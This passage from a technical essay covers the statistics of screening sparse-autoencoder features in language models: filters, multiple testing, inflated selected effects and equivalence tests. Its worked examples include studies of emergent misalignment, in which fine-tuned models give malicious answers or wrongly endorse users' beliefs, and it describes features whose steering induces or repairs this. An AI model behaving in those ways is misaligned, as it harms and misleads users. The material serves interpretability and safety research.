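But these counts include each combination of feature and prompt five times, once per edit. The selected features' 35 corrections come from only 14 combinations, while the random features' 8 corrections come from 8. Counted by combination, the rates are about 0.38% and 0.29%, too close to tell apart with so few cases. The selected features' corrections tended to recur under several edits, which suggests a more robust effect on those few prompts.

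The direction of the effects was also unstable. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues reworded the prompt or reordered the options, edits often switched between pushing towards and away from the right answer, and selected features were no more consistent than random ones. Stronger edits did not reliably have larger effects either. The margin change grew at each step from one to two to four standard deviations in only 51.8% of cases, so a slope test would suit about half of them. Guo and colleagues found more stable directions in a different setting. The model's gradient predicted the direction correctly for 753 of 756 selected cases when they steered by two standard deviations, and for 712 at ten.

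Effects on margins and on answers differed most for features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose with an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. At the last token, these features moved the margin by 1.76, more than seven times as much as random features did. But they corrected 0.33% of wrong answers, compared with 0.35% for random features. Whether they look more important than random features therefore depends on whether they are ranked by margin or by corrections.

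### Metrics with a floor, and what replaces an activation

Researchers knew early on that such choices could change their findings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, which move information between token positions. The task was again to complete a sentence about Mary and John. They changed the prompt so that the model no longer predicted the right name, then restored one head's original activation and measured how far the prediction recovered. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads.

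Earlier work had identified two heads that make the right name less likely. Restoring either head should lower that name's probability, but the probability was already down to 3% on the changed prompts, so it could fall by at most 3 percentage points. A head counted as detected only if it lowered the probability by at least 2.7 points, and one of the two lowered it by only 2.2. The difference in logits has no such floor, and it detected both heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend it over probability for this reason.

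The result also depended on how they changed the prompt. One method swapped in another name, and the other added random noise to the model's representation of the name. With probability as the metric, each method detected six of 13 heads from the earlier work, but not the same six. Zhang and Nanda prefer the swap, because adding noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training and may disrupt the mechanism under study.

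Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of instability for whole circuits in three small models. They calculated the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same set and repeated the analysis, the average overlap was 0.56. With paraphrased prompts it was 0.80, but that average leaves out one of the three tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets for calling a circuit stable.

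Changing the analysis settings could alter the circuit more than redrawing the prompts. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the analysis on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a task about comparing years. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally accurate, each giving a different answer from the full model on 19 or 20% of prompts. But they ranged from 10 to 28 connections, and one had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. On the task with Mary and John, the lowest overlap was 0.07, but instability is less surprising there because every circuit gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

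Trying all seven versions and publishing the neatest circuit adds comparisons. Méloux and colleagues write that varying the strength of the added noise, however, means "changing the experimental question", because the components that handle a slightly noisy input need not be those that handle a very noisy one. No correction for multiple testing can reconcile two such circuits, so a report has to state which noise strength it used, and preferably give results for several.

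### A dictionary trained from another seed

SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different dictionaries. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether the effect of an ablation stays the same when the seed changes. Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings with five SAEs each. Li sampled 128 features from every SAE and paired each with one feature in each of the other four, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall.

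Li then ablated the feature and its match separately and compared the two changes in the model's output on the same images. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the feature. Ablation has the advantage of not requiring a choice of strength.

| Setting | Pairs that passed (of 2,560) | Features that passed with all four matches (of 640) |
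|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

These shares are far above chance. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Li's measure is the squared difference divided by the squared size of the first change, with a cutoff of 0.25. Changing the cutoff changes the shares but not the order of the settings. With a cutoff of 0.1, 7.5% of pairs pass in the first setting and 61% in the third, and with 0.5 the shares are 16% and 75%.

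In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions, both for reading the feature and for writing it back, still failed. Some pairs might have failed because the second SAE split one feature into several, so Li tried replacing each match with the best weighted combination of all the second SAE's features. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 in the first setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third.

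Li compared the whole output of image models, so the shares for a single behaviour of a language model could be quite different. A team could still use the same test by matching the effective features from its screen to a second dictionary, ablating the matches, and reporting how many change the behaviour by a similar amount. If the team also added the second dictionary's own discoveries to its list, it would have to correct for another 10,000 features.

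## How should a sweep be split into filtering, screening and confirmation?

The example screen has 10,000 features, but the SAE that Wang and colleagues trained for OpenAI's GPT-4o has 2.1 million. At 400 edited runs per feature, screening them all would take 840 million runs, or nearly 27 years on one machine at one second per run. Teams therefore begin with a filter, a score that takes little compute and picks out the features worth editing. They screen only those features, and careful teams then retest the best ones on fresh data.

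A shortlist also reduces the correction for multiple tests. With 400 runs per arm and a 50% base rate, the Bonferroni cutoff is 19.7 points for 2.1 million features and 14.3 points for a shortlist of 1,000. But no later stage can recover a feature that the filter dropped, however strong its effect, and readers can't tell from the final list that anything is missing.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

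Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They looked for the features responsible in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. The top 1,000 went on to the next step.
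2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000, at a fixed strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation in that layer. A grader model scored the answers to the same 44 prompts from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned.
3. They took the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature they kept the highest strength at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
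4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects at those strengths.

The 10% limit on incoherence is the only absolute cutoff for features here. The numbers 1,000, 40 and 10 are list lengths, so, as with a percentile cutoff, the count of ten doesn't measure how many features have an effect. Steering with the ten features in the opposite direction also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is good evidence that their effects are real. A feature selected by chance would probably have failed that check.

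Missed features are the bigger worry. In step 2, the chance of missing one depends on the number of answers per feature. With one answer to each of the 44 prompts, a feature that raises the misalignment rate from zero to 5% would have about a 10% chance of producing no misaligned answers. More answers per prompt would reduce this risk, but they would not recover a feature that missed the step 1 cutoff by ranking 1,001st.

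The ranks of the final ten, which are 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, give some evidence about that risk. If rank made no difference within the top 1,000, all ten would fall in the first 573 places only 0.4% of the time. So a larger rise in activity seems to go with a stronger effect, and the absence of any after 573 suggests that extending the list to features with smaller rises would have added little.

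The result depended more on the text used for the ranking. Wang and colleagues repeated step 1 on samples of the fine-tuning data, as a team would have to if it didn't yet know which prompts bring out the bad behaviour. The four strongest features still ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000.

### Features at the other end of the ranking

The filter in step 1 was also one-sided, because it selected only features that became more active and so missed any whose activity fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) applied the same method to the 1,000 features at the bottom of the ranking, but tested whether switching a feature back on would repair the misaligned models.

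Several did, and the feature whose activity had fallen the most, out of all 2.1 million, repaired the models better than any other. It responds to explanatory, advice-giving text and is highly active at the start of the assistant's turn. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. The original filter had excluded it because its activity had fallen rather than risen.

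A two-sided filter alone might not have been enough to find these features. Many of the best features for repair did little to misalign the original model when steered negatively, so a screen that tested only for harm would have dropped them too. A team has to decide before filtering whether it wants features that can cause a behaviour, prevent it, or both.

The ten best repair features rank between 1st and 950th from the bottom, two of them beyond 850th. Unlike at the top of the ranking, there is no long gap before the limit of 1,000, so others probably lie beyond it.

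### Filtering by attribution

A rise in a feature's activity is only indirect evidence that the feature matters, because fine-tuning changes many features unrelated to the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead estimated each feature's causal effect. They took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt in each pair. They then estimated how much each feature had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the acceptable one.

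They then steered with the top 100 features ranked by attribution and the top 100 ranked by activity. More features from the attribution list than from the activity list could raise or lower misalignment, and their average effect was larger. They used 148 pairs to study a second behaviour, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, and found the same pattern. One feature ranked first for both behaviours. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and unwarranted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

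These comparisons use lists of 100 features, whereas the original study steered 1,000. They show that attribution makes better use of a short list, but they don't measure how much the longer list missed, because a feature outside the top 100 by activity might still have been in the top 1,000. Attribution is also more practical because it needs only one model, while ranking by change in activity requires a version from before the problem appeared.

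The estimate comes from attribution patching, the method that Sarkar and Deka used in place of ablating every feature. Suppose an edit changes an activation a by a vector δ, and let M be the output score of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. Attribution patching approximates the edit's effect by

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g · δ

where g is the gradient, the slope of M in every direction at the unedited activation. To ablate a feature with activity f and direction d, δ is −f d, and the estimate is −f (g · d). One forward and one backward pass through the model give g, and each feature then costs only a little arithmetic. (Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the activation's component along d in place of f, and set it to its average instead of zero.)

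The attribution estimate multiplies the slope by the feature's activity, so it favours features that contributed to an answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the slope alone is better for finding features that could produce the answer if switched on. An ablation screen therefore needs attribution as its filter, while a steering screen might do better with the slope.

### Where a first-order estimate fails

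The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole edit, and it fails badly when the model's answer has a probability close to 100%. Suppose there are two possible answers and the logit of the first is 5 higher, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. Ablating a feature lowers this margin by 6 logits, and the probability drops to 26.9%, a fall of 72 points. But the probability curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the slope predicts a fall of only 4 points. A filter based on this estimate could discard a feature with one of the largest effects in the dictionary.

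Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with the next term of the expansion:

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. The reliability score is the size of the term containing H divided by the size of the first-order estimate. The estimate is usually sound when the score is well below 1, but the error may be as large as the estimate when the score is near 1. In the example above the score is 3, so the feature would be flagged.

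Zhang and Wang found most of the error in the layers after the edited component, where the edit passes through many further nonlinear steps. Earlier corrections had targeted the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component, and the two were practically uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

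Their remedy is to estimate every component with the first-order term alone, flag those with a high reliability score, and calculate the second-order term only for those, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. A large edit may need several small steps, with the slope and curvature recalculated at each. In the two-answer example, adding the second-order term once raises the predicted fall from 4 to 16 points, still far from the actual 72. Taking six steps of one logit each gives 74. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

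Zhang and Wang do not settle how much extra curvature an SAE's nonlinear encoder adds. For filtering, though, the estimate only has to rank the right features near the top. Encouragingly, Guo and colleagues found that the gradient usually predicted the direction of an ablation's effect correctly. One safeguard that takes little compute is to ablate a few hundred features from below the filter's cutoff and count how many have large effects.

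### Choosing by description

Some teams add a filter that relies on human judgement. Vetter and colleagues looked for features behind emergent misalignment in four open models. For each fine-tuning domain, they took the 200 features whose activity rose most and the 200 whose activity fell most, and read a short description of each. They then picked about 30 features per model. Among those that rose, they favoured descriptions of jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, and among those that fell, descriptions of refusal or safety guidance. About 20% of the candidates made a well-behaved model misaligned when steered. Steering the strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

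To check that the descriptions had helped, they also steered 50 random features from the same pool in each of three models. For each feature they recorded the highest misalignment rate at any strength that kept incoherence within 10%:

| Model | Chosen by description | Random from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

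Testing promising features at some extra strengths favours the chosen group, but it could hardly produce a gap this large when the unedited rate is near zero. Fifty features that average 0.06% have rates adding up to about 3%, so no random feature in Gemma 2 or Llama reached the lowest threshold of 5%.

This doesn't prove that filtering by description found every effective feature. If ten features in a pool of 200 were effective, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten about 5% of the time. Effective features with dull descriptions may remain in the pool, and a team that searches only for sinister descriptions will never test them.

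Within the shortlist, Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's rank by activity change and its effect when steered. This seems to conflict with the ranks in GPT-4o, but Vetter and colleagues compared hand-picked features from a much narrower range, where a modest relationship would be hard to see. Activity change can be used to produce a shortlist, but it is safer not to use it to order the features within it.

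### When a filter leaves the error rate intact

After filtering, a team wants to run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) on the shortlist alone, with m equal to its length. This is valid if a null feature's score on the filter is independent of the chance errors in its later test. The p-values of the null features on the shortlist are then still spread evenly between 0 and 1, as BH requires. Statisticians call this independent filtering. (The tests must also meet BH's usual conditions on dependence.)

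Filtering by firing rate on separate text meets the condition, as does filtering by attribution calculated on answers not used in the screen. The activity filter of Wang and colleagues also meets it with respect to sampling noise, because it uses no steered answers. But Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank features, screen them and choose the steering strength, so the effects on their list have been shown only for those prompts.

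Filtering on the measured effect and then testing with the same runs violates the condition. Suppose the team runs the example screen with 400 runs per arm, keeps the 1,000 features with the largest estimated effects, and applies BH at 10% as though it had tested only those. The largest p-value among them is about 0.092, which is below BH's limit of 0.1 for the last feature on the list. BH therefore accepts all 1,000, though about 893 of them are null.

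A less obvious mistake is to reuse the unedited runs used to select features as the baseline for ablation. Suppose a team looks for features that are active where the behaviour appeared, and then ablates each feature only on the prompts where it fired. Some of those prompts showed the behaviour by luck, so it will appear less often in the new, edited runs even when the feature does nothing. Fresh baseline runs remove the problem.

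A valid filter can still discard most of the features worth finding. Choosing 1,000 features at random from the example screen would leave BH's guarantee intact but lose, on average, 18 of the 20 strong features.

### Dividing four million edited runs

A team without a good free filter can use a small screen as the filter for a larger one. The example screen makes 4 million edited runs in a single stage, 400 for each feature. The team could instead give every feature 200 edited runs, promote the 1,000 with the largest absolute estimates, and give each of those 2,000 fresh runs. That also comes to 4 million. (As before, each edited run has an unedited counterpart, so the totals double in every design.)

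The first stage now has a standard error of 5 points, and a feature needs an estimated effect of about 8.3 points to be promoted. About 18 strong features, 60 weak ones and 922 nulls pass. The second stage has a standard error of 1.6 points, and applying BH at 10% to only the new runs gives a cutoff near 4.5 points. Practically every promoted strong feature exceeds that cutoff.

Other divisions of the same budget give:

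| Edited runs per feature, first stage | Edited runs for each of the top 1,000 | Strong features found (of 20) | Weak features found (of 300) | Null features on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,500 | 8.8 | 25 | 4 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 13.7 | 27 | 4 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 18.3 | 22 | 4 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 9 | 3 |
| 350 | 500 | 19.0 | 3 | 2 |
| 400 | No second stage | 13.8 | 1 | 2 |

A first stage of 50 runs eliminates more than half of the strong features. The standard error is 10 points, so a feature needs an estimated effect of at least 16.5 points to be promoted, which is more than the strong features' true effect. The 3,500 runs in the second stage then go to a list made up almost entirely of null features. With 100 runs in the first stage, the two-stage design does no better on strong features than the single-stage design.

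A team that wants only the strong features should put about three quarters of its edited runs into the first stage, while one that also wants weak features gains from a larger second stage. Promoting more features also helps. With 200 runs in the first stage, promoting 2,000 features and giving each 1,000 runs finds 19.2 strong features instead of 18.3, but only about 8 weak ones.

The table can also be used to judge filters that need no edited runs. If such a filter cuts the 10,000 features to 1,000, each remaining feature can have 4,000 edited runs, enough to detect any strong feature among them. The filter beats the design with 200 and 2,000 runs only if it keeps at least 19 of the 20 strong features. Checking this in a real dictionary requires editing some of the features that the filter rejected.

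The team can include the first-stage runs in the final test, as long as the correction still counts all 10,000 features and gives those that were never promoted a p-value of 1. The list then has about 18 strong features, 18 weak ones and one null. If the team pools all 2,200 runs but corrects for only 1,000 features, the list has about 72 entries, and 15 of them are null. That is 21% instead of the intended 10%, because the promoted nulls had lucky first-stage results, which the pooled test counts again.

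### Why selected effects look too large

A feature with a true effect of 4 points can pass a 10-point cutoff only if chance adds at least 6. In the example screen with 400 runs per arm, the average measured effect of the weak features that pass is about 11.5 points, nearly three times their true effect. The estimates are unbiased across all weak features, but they are too high among those that pass because the cutoff selects the estimates that chance raised.

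The average estimate after selection is

δ + SE × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − δ)/SE

where δ is the true effect, c the cutoff and φ the height of the normal curve. (This leaves out the tiny chance of passing in the wrong direction.) Strong features that pass at 10 points measure 15.5 on average, so they are hardly inflated. At Bonferroni's cutoff of 16.1 points, however, they measure 18.5, because a strict cutoff lets in only the luckiest. Null features that pass at 10 points measure 11.0 in one direction or the other. A reader who sees an estimate of 11 therefore can't tell a null feature from a weak one.

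*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in online experiments at Meta, where the product changes that tested best deliver less than expected after launch. The bias is larger when the cutoff is higher or the data are noisier, and smaller when the true effect is larger.

The simplest way to correct estimates inflated by selection is to measure the selected features again on fresh runs. In the design with 200 and 2,000 runs, the 60 weak features that are promoted have an average measured effect of about 11 points in the first stage and 4 in the second. But the second stage also has a cutoff, and the weak features that pass it average 5.6 points. Getting an unbiased estimate for each of the roughly 45 features on the final list requires another round of runs, with no selection afterwards. At 2,000 edited runs per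 feature, that adds about 90,000 runs, or 2% of the budget.

Shrinkage needs no new runs. It pulls each estimate x towards zero:

shrunken estimate = x × v/(v + SE²)

Here v is the variance of the true effects. In the example screen v is only 0.93, because nearly all the true effects are zero, while SE² is 12.5. Every estimate then shrinks by 93%, which is absurd for the strong features. Mudd and colleagues avoid this by giving each experiment its own variance, (x² + v)/4, so that large estimates shrink less:

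| Measured effect | Average true effect of features with that estimate | Same shrinkage for all | Mudd and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 points | 3.3 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| 15 points | 13.2 | 1.0 | 12.3 |

Their method works well at 15 points but leaves far too much at 11.5, where more than half of the features have no effect. It suits experiments with many moderate effects better than a dictionary in which 97% of features have none. A team could instead use its screen to estimate the whole distribution of true effects, but with only 20 strong features the upper end would be uncertain.

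Mudd and colleagues also explain that a Bayesian estimate with a correct prior needs no further correction for selection when a team tests many different changes and reports the winners. It does need an explicit correction when the team tests one change repeatedly and reports only the successful tests. A screen of different features resembles the first case, while trying one feature on five sets of prompts and publishing only the best result is the second.

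A confidence interval can be corrected for selection too. The ordinary 95% interval for an estimate of 11 points is 4.1 to 17.9. The corrected interval contains the true effects for which 11 would be an unsurprising result among estimates that passed the 10-point cutoff. It runs from −1.5 to 16.7, which includes zero. For an estimate of 20 points, far above the cutoff, the correction barely changes the interval, from 13.1–26.9 to 12.7–26.9.

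### Confirmation on prompts the screen never used

Repeating runs on the same prompts averages out sampling noise, but the result still depends on which prompts were chosen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept separate prompts for this reason. They aimed to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising a model during fine-tuning whenever it pushed certain features in the harmful direction, so they first had to find those features.

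The screen in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a dictionary of about 131,000 features and kept the 250 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning and the 250 whose activity fell most. Steering each feature in both directions tested whether it could cause misalignment in the original model and repair it in the fine-tuned one. The best 40 from each group were then steered at a range of strengths, again with a 10% limit on incoherence, and 20 features were selected. Selection used the 44 prompts from the GPT-4o study, and the final evaluation used 29 others.

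On average across six fine-tuning domains, the penalty reduced misalignment on the 29 new prompts by 93% and increased the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. A strong penalty reduced misalignment more on the 44 prompts used to select the features than on the new ones, as expected when the same prompts are used for selection and testing. The trends were otherwise similar, so the features' effect generalised beyond the selection prompts.

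Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested what each stage contributed. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 with the largest changes in activity reduced it partly, and penalising the 20 that had also passed the steering tests reduced it much more. The filter found some relevant features, but steering was needed to separate them from features whose activity had merely changed.

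The evaluation tests the 20 features as a set, so a penalty on them could work well even if several did nothing. To confirm each feature individually, the team would have to steer it on the 29 held-out prompts. At ten answers per prompt, that takes 5,800 runs for all 20 features, steering in one direction only. Screening 500 features in two models takes 44,000 runs, even with only one answer to each of the 44 prompts.

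## Does a short list mean that few features matter?

With 400 runs per arm and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) at 10%, the example screen lists about 17 of its 10,000 features. A reader might conclude that few features individually have a large effect, that the others have no effect, or that the behaviour depends on only a few features.

The short list supports the conclusion that few features have large effects on their own, at least for this edit and these prompts. The screen finds about 70% of features with a true effect of 15 points and 95% of those with 19, so it is very unlikely to have missed hundreds of features with effects that large. But about 305 of the unlisted features also have a real effect. The length of the list also doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the listed features account for, because the screen never edited two features together.

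### Weak effects that the screen misses

A feature with a true effect of 4 points has only a 0.4% chance of reaching the BH cutoff of about 13.3 points. The screen therefore lists only one or two of the 300 weak features, and a repeat would almost certainly list different ones. Finding 80% of the weak features with BH would take about 4,500 runs per arm, eleven times as many as the screen used.

The features missing from the list matter for any claim about the total effect. The true effects of the 300 weak features add up to 1,200 points and those of the 20 strong ones to 300, so four fifths of the total comes from features that this screen almost never lists.

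Power can be this low in real data too. Efron analysed the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. He estimated that about 7% of the genes, roughly 410, differed between the groups. Only 51 genes had an estimated probability of 20% or less of being null, and only 11% of the genes that truly differed met that standard. A gene's absence from the list was therefore weak evidence that it did not differ.

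### Showing that an effect is negligible

A high p-value is not evidence that a feature does nothing, since a noisy screen gives high p-values to features with real effects as well. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The usual version is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain for life scientists and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explained for psychologists:

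1. Choose Δ, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the true effect is Δ or more.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the true effect is −Δ or less.
4. If both tests reject at the 5% level, call the effect negligible.

This reverses the minimum-effect test TREAT, which assumes that an effect is small until the data show otherwise. For an estimate x, an equivalence test at the 5% level comes down to

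|x| + 1.645 × SE < Δ

or, in other words, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. For the null features in the example screen, the share that would pass is:

| Runs per arm | Δ = 10 points | Δ = 5 points | Δ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,600 | nearly 100% | 76% | 0% |
| 3,200 | nearly 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 12,800 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 88% |

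At 400 runs per arm, 1.645 standard errors are 5.8 points, so even a feature with a measured effect of exactly zero can't pass with a limit of 5 points. The team has no evidence that any single feature in its dictionary has an effect below 5 points, no matter how many features failed BH.

An effect can also be both real and negligible. With 3,200 runs per arm, an estimated effect of 2.8 points differs from zero with a p-value of 0.025, but its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 4.9 points, which is within a limit of 5 points for negligible effects.

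The claim that every unlisted feature is negligible is much harder to support, because one unlucky estimate can defeat it. With Δ at 5 points, the team would need about 100,000 runs per arm for a 50% chance of supporting it, since the weak features' effects are only one point inside the limit. The team could more realistically run BH on the equivalence p-values, which gives a list of negligible features with a limited share of mistakes.

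There is no universal rule for choosing Δ. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force. Acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to cause this, so they suggest a limit of 0.1. Similarly, a team that wants to rule out any single feature as the explanation for a 30-point rise in some behaviour could use a limit of 10 points. That limit would be far too loose for ruling out a joint contribution from many features. Each of the 300 weak features is negligible by a 5-point standard, but together they could matter more than the strong ones.

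### Counting features without listing them

A team can estimate how many features have an effect even when it can't identify them. The best-known method comes from the statistician John Storey. The p-values of null features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real effects crowd towards 0. Most p-values above some value λ therefore belong to null features, and their number gives an estimate of the total:

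number of null features ≈ (number of features with p > λ) / (1 − λ)

In the example screen, about 4,927 features have a p-value above 0.5. Doubling this gives an estimate of 9,853 null features, which leaves 147 with an effect, while the true number is 320. The estimate also has a standard error of about 100, so one screen might give 50 and the next 250.

The method runs low because weak features often have high p-values too. *Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (2024) gives the value that the estimated null share approaches as the number of features grows:

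π₀ + π₁ × (1 − F₁(λ)) / (1 − λ)

Here π₀ is the true share of null features, π₁ is the share with an effect, and F₁(λ) is the probability that a feature with an effect has a p-value of at most λ. In the example, 29% of the 300 4-point features have p-values above 0.5. The method doubles that share, so it counts about 173 of them as null.

Raising λ reduces this bias but leaves fewer p-values to count. At λ = 0.8 the average estimate rises only to 160, and the standard error doubles to 200. With the same number of runs, no choice of λ brings the average above about 162. More runs also reduce the bias, which disappears when no real effect has a p-value above λ (*Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion*, 2022). At 3,200 runs per arm the average estimate is 317, but the standard error stays near 100 because it comes from the null features, whose p-values have the same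 spread however many runs there are.

When all features share one baseline of 400 runs, the estimate of how many are null can be badly wrong. If the baseline happens to be exactly right, the features' measured effects cluster more tightly than the standard error implies, and the formula gives about 12,900 null features out of 10,000. If the baseline is 5 points too low, the formula gives about 7,200 features with an effect. Efron had the same problem with his HIV data, where the theoretical null distribution gave an impossible null share of 118%. With enough runs, Storey's method also counts features with only small side effects.

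The alternative is to estimate the whole distribution of true effects. In *False discovery rates*, Stephens (2016) criticises Storey's method and similar ones for treating almost all results near zero as null. Suppose no feature is null, and the true effects follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals one standard error. Storey's formula with λ = 0.5 would still give a null share of 73%.

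Stephens assumes instead that effects become steadily rarer as they get larger, with a single peak at zero. His method, ash, uses each estimate and its standard error to model the true effects as a mixture of exact zeros and bell curves of different widths centred on zero. A more flexible version allows for lopsided distributions. When the single-peak assumption held in his simulations, ash's estimates of the share of zero effects were lower and more accurate than those of the older methods, though still usually too high. Ash also estimates how many effects exceed any given size, which is more useful to a team than a count of all nonzero effects.

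The single-peak assumption is reasonable for a real dictionary, but the example screen violates it because it has no effects between 0 and 4 points. In a simulation with two separate peaks, ash slightly underestimated the share of null features. At 400 runs per arm, the data can barely distinguish 300 features with an effect of 4 points from 400 features with effects spread evenly from 0 to 6 points, because both groups have the same sum of effects and the same sum of squared effects. Stephens notes that data can put an upper limit on the share of null features but not a lower limit, since every feature might have a minuscule effect.

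### When removing one feature changes nothing

Even perfect estimates of single effects would leave open how many features the behaviour depends on. Suppose ablating features A and B together lowers the rate of a behaviour by 20 points. Their separate effects could still be very different:

| How the features work | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each handles half of the prompts | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |
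| Either one is enough | 0 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| The model needs both | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

If either of two features is enough to produce the behaviour, a screen that ablates one at a time will miss both. More runs won't help, because each feature's single effect really is zero. If the model needs both features, their single effects add up to twice the joint effect. Effects also can't add up indefinitely, because a behaviour that starts at 50% can rise by only 50 points. The true effects in the example screen total 1,500 points.

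SAEs can produce the pattern in the first row by splitting one concept across several features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two features of Pythia-160M that push the activations in similar directions, although one fires on definite articles and the other on possessives. If an SAE splits a concept with a 20-point effect into ten features that each fire on a tenth of the prompts, each feature has a 2-point effect, which would eventually show up with more runs.

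Models also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers, though it was imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation that needs no backup to switch on. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57% of the preference for the right answer. Many other neurons pushed against the right answer all the time, in proportion to the main signal. Weakening that signal therefore also weakens the opposition, so an ablation lowers the preference by less than the signal had contributed. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded to changes in the main signal, and 52 of those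 opposed it. (The proportion depends on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the units.)

In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron carried more than half of the preference, so a behaviour can depend heavily on very few units. A short list of effective neurons would not have been enough to support this conclusion without a measurement of that neuron's share.

Ablating features together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their single effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated related features of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The combined effect on later features was 0.74 times the sum of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy. But if either feature were enough on its own, the joint effect would exceed the sum. A ratio below 1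 fits features that the model needs together, or effects that have nearly reached their limit.

### Ablating whole sets

A dictionary of 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs, and testing each pair with 400 edited runs would take 20 billion runs. Researchers who want to find joint effects therefore have to choose which sets of features to test in advance. Ablating features with similar directions together would catch many concepts that are split across several features, but it would miss backup features that have a different direction.

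Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks that it had to work out from the prompt: copying a word that followed an earlier sequence, giving the label for certain trigger words, applying rules about invented categories, and translating words. For each task, they selected the features that fired at the last token of nearly every prompt and set them all to zero together. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

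They repeated this with three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 features. The table gives the number of features removed and the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points. In brackets is the average loss from 20 random sets of the same size and similar activity:

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 features: 4.3 (1.7) | 5 features: 34.9 (4.3) | 4 features: 35.7 (4.2) |
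| Labels | 25 features: 23.5 (6.6) | 9 features: 81.6 (6.4) | 14 features: 80.1 (5.3) |
| Invented rules | 78 features: 28.7 (5.6) | 22 features: 52.9 (4.3) | 20 features: 82.1 (7.9) |
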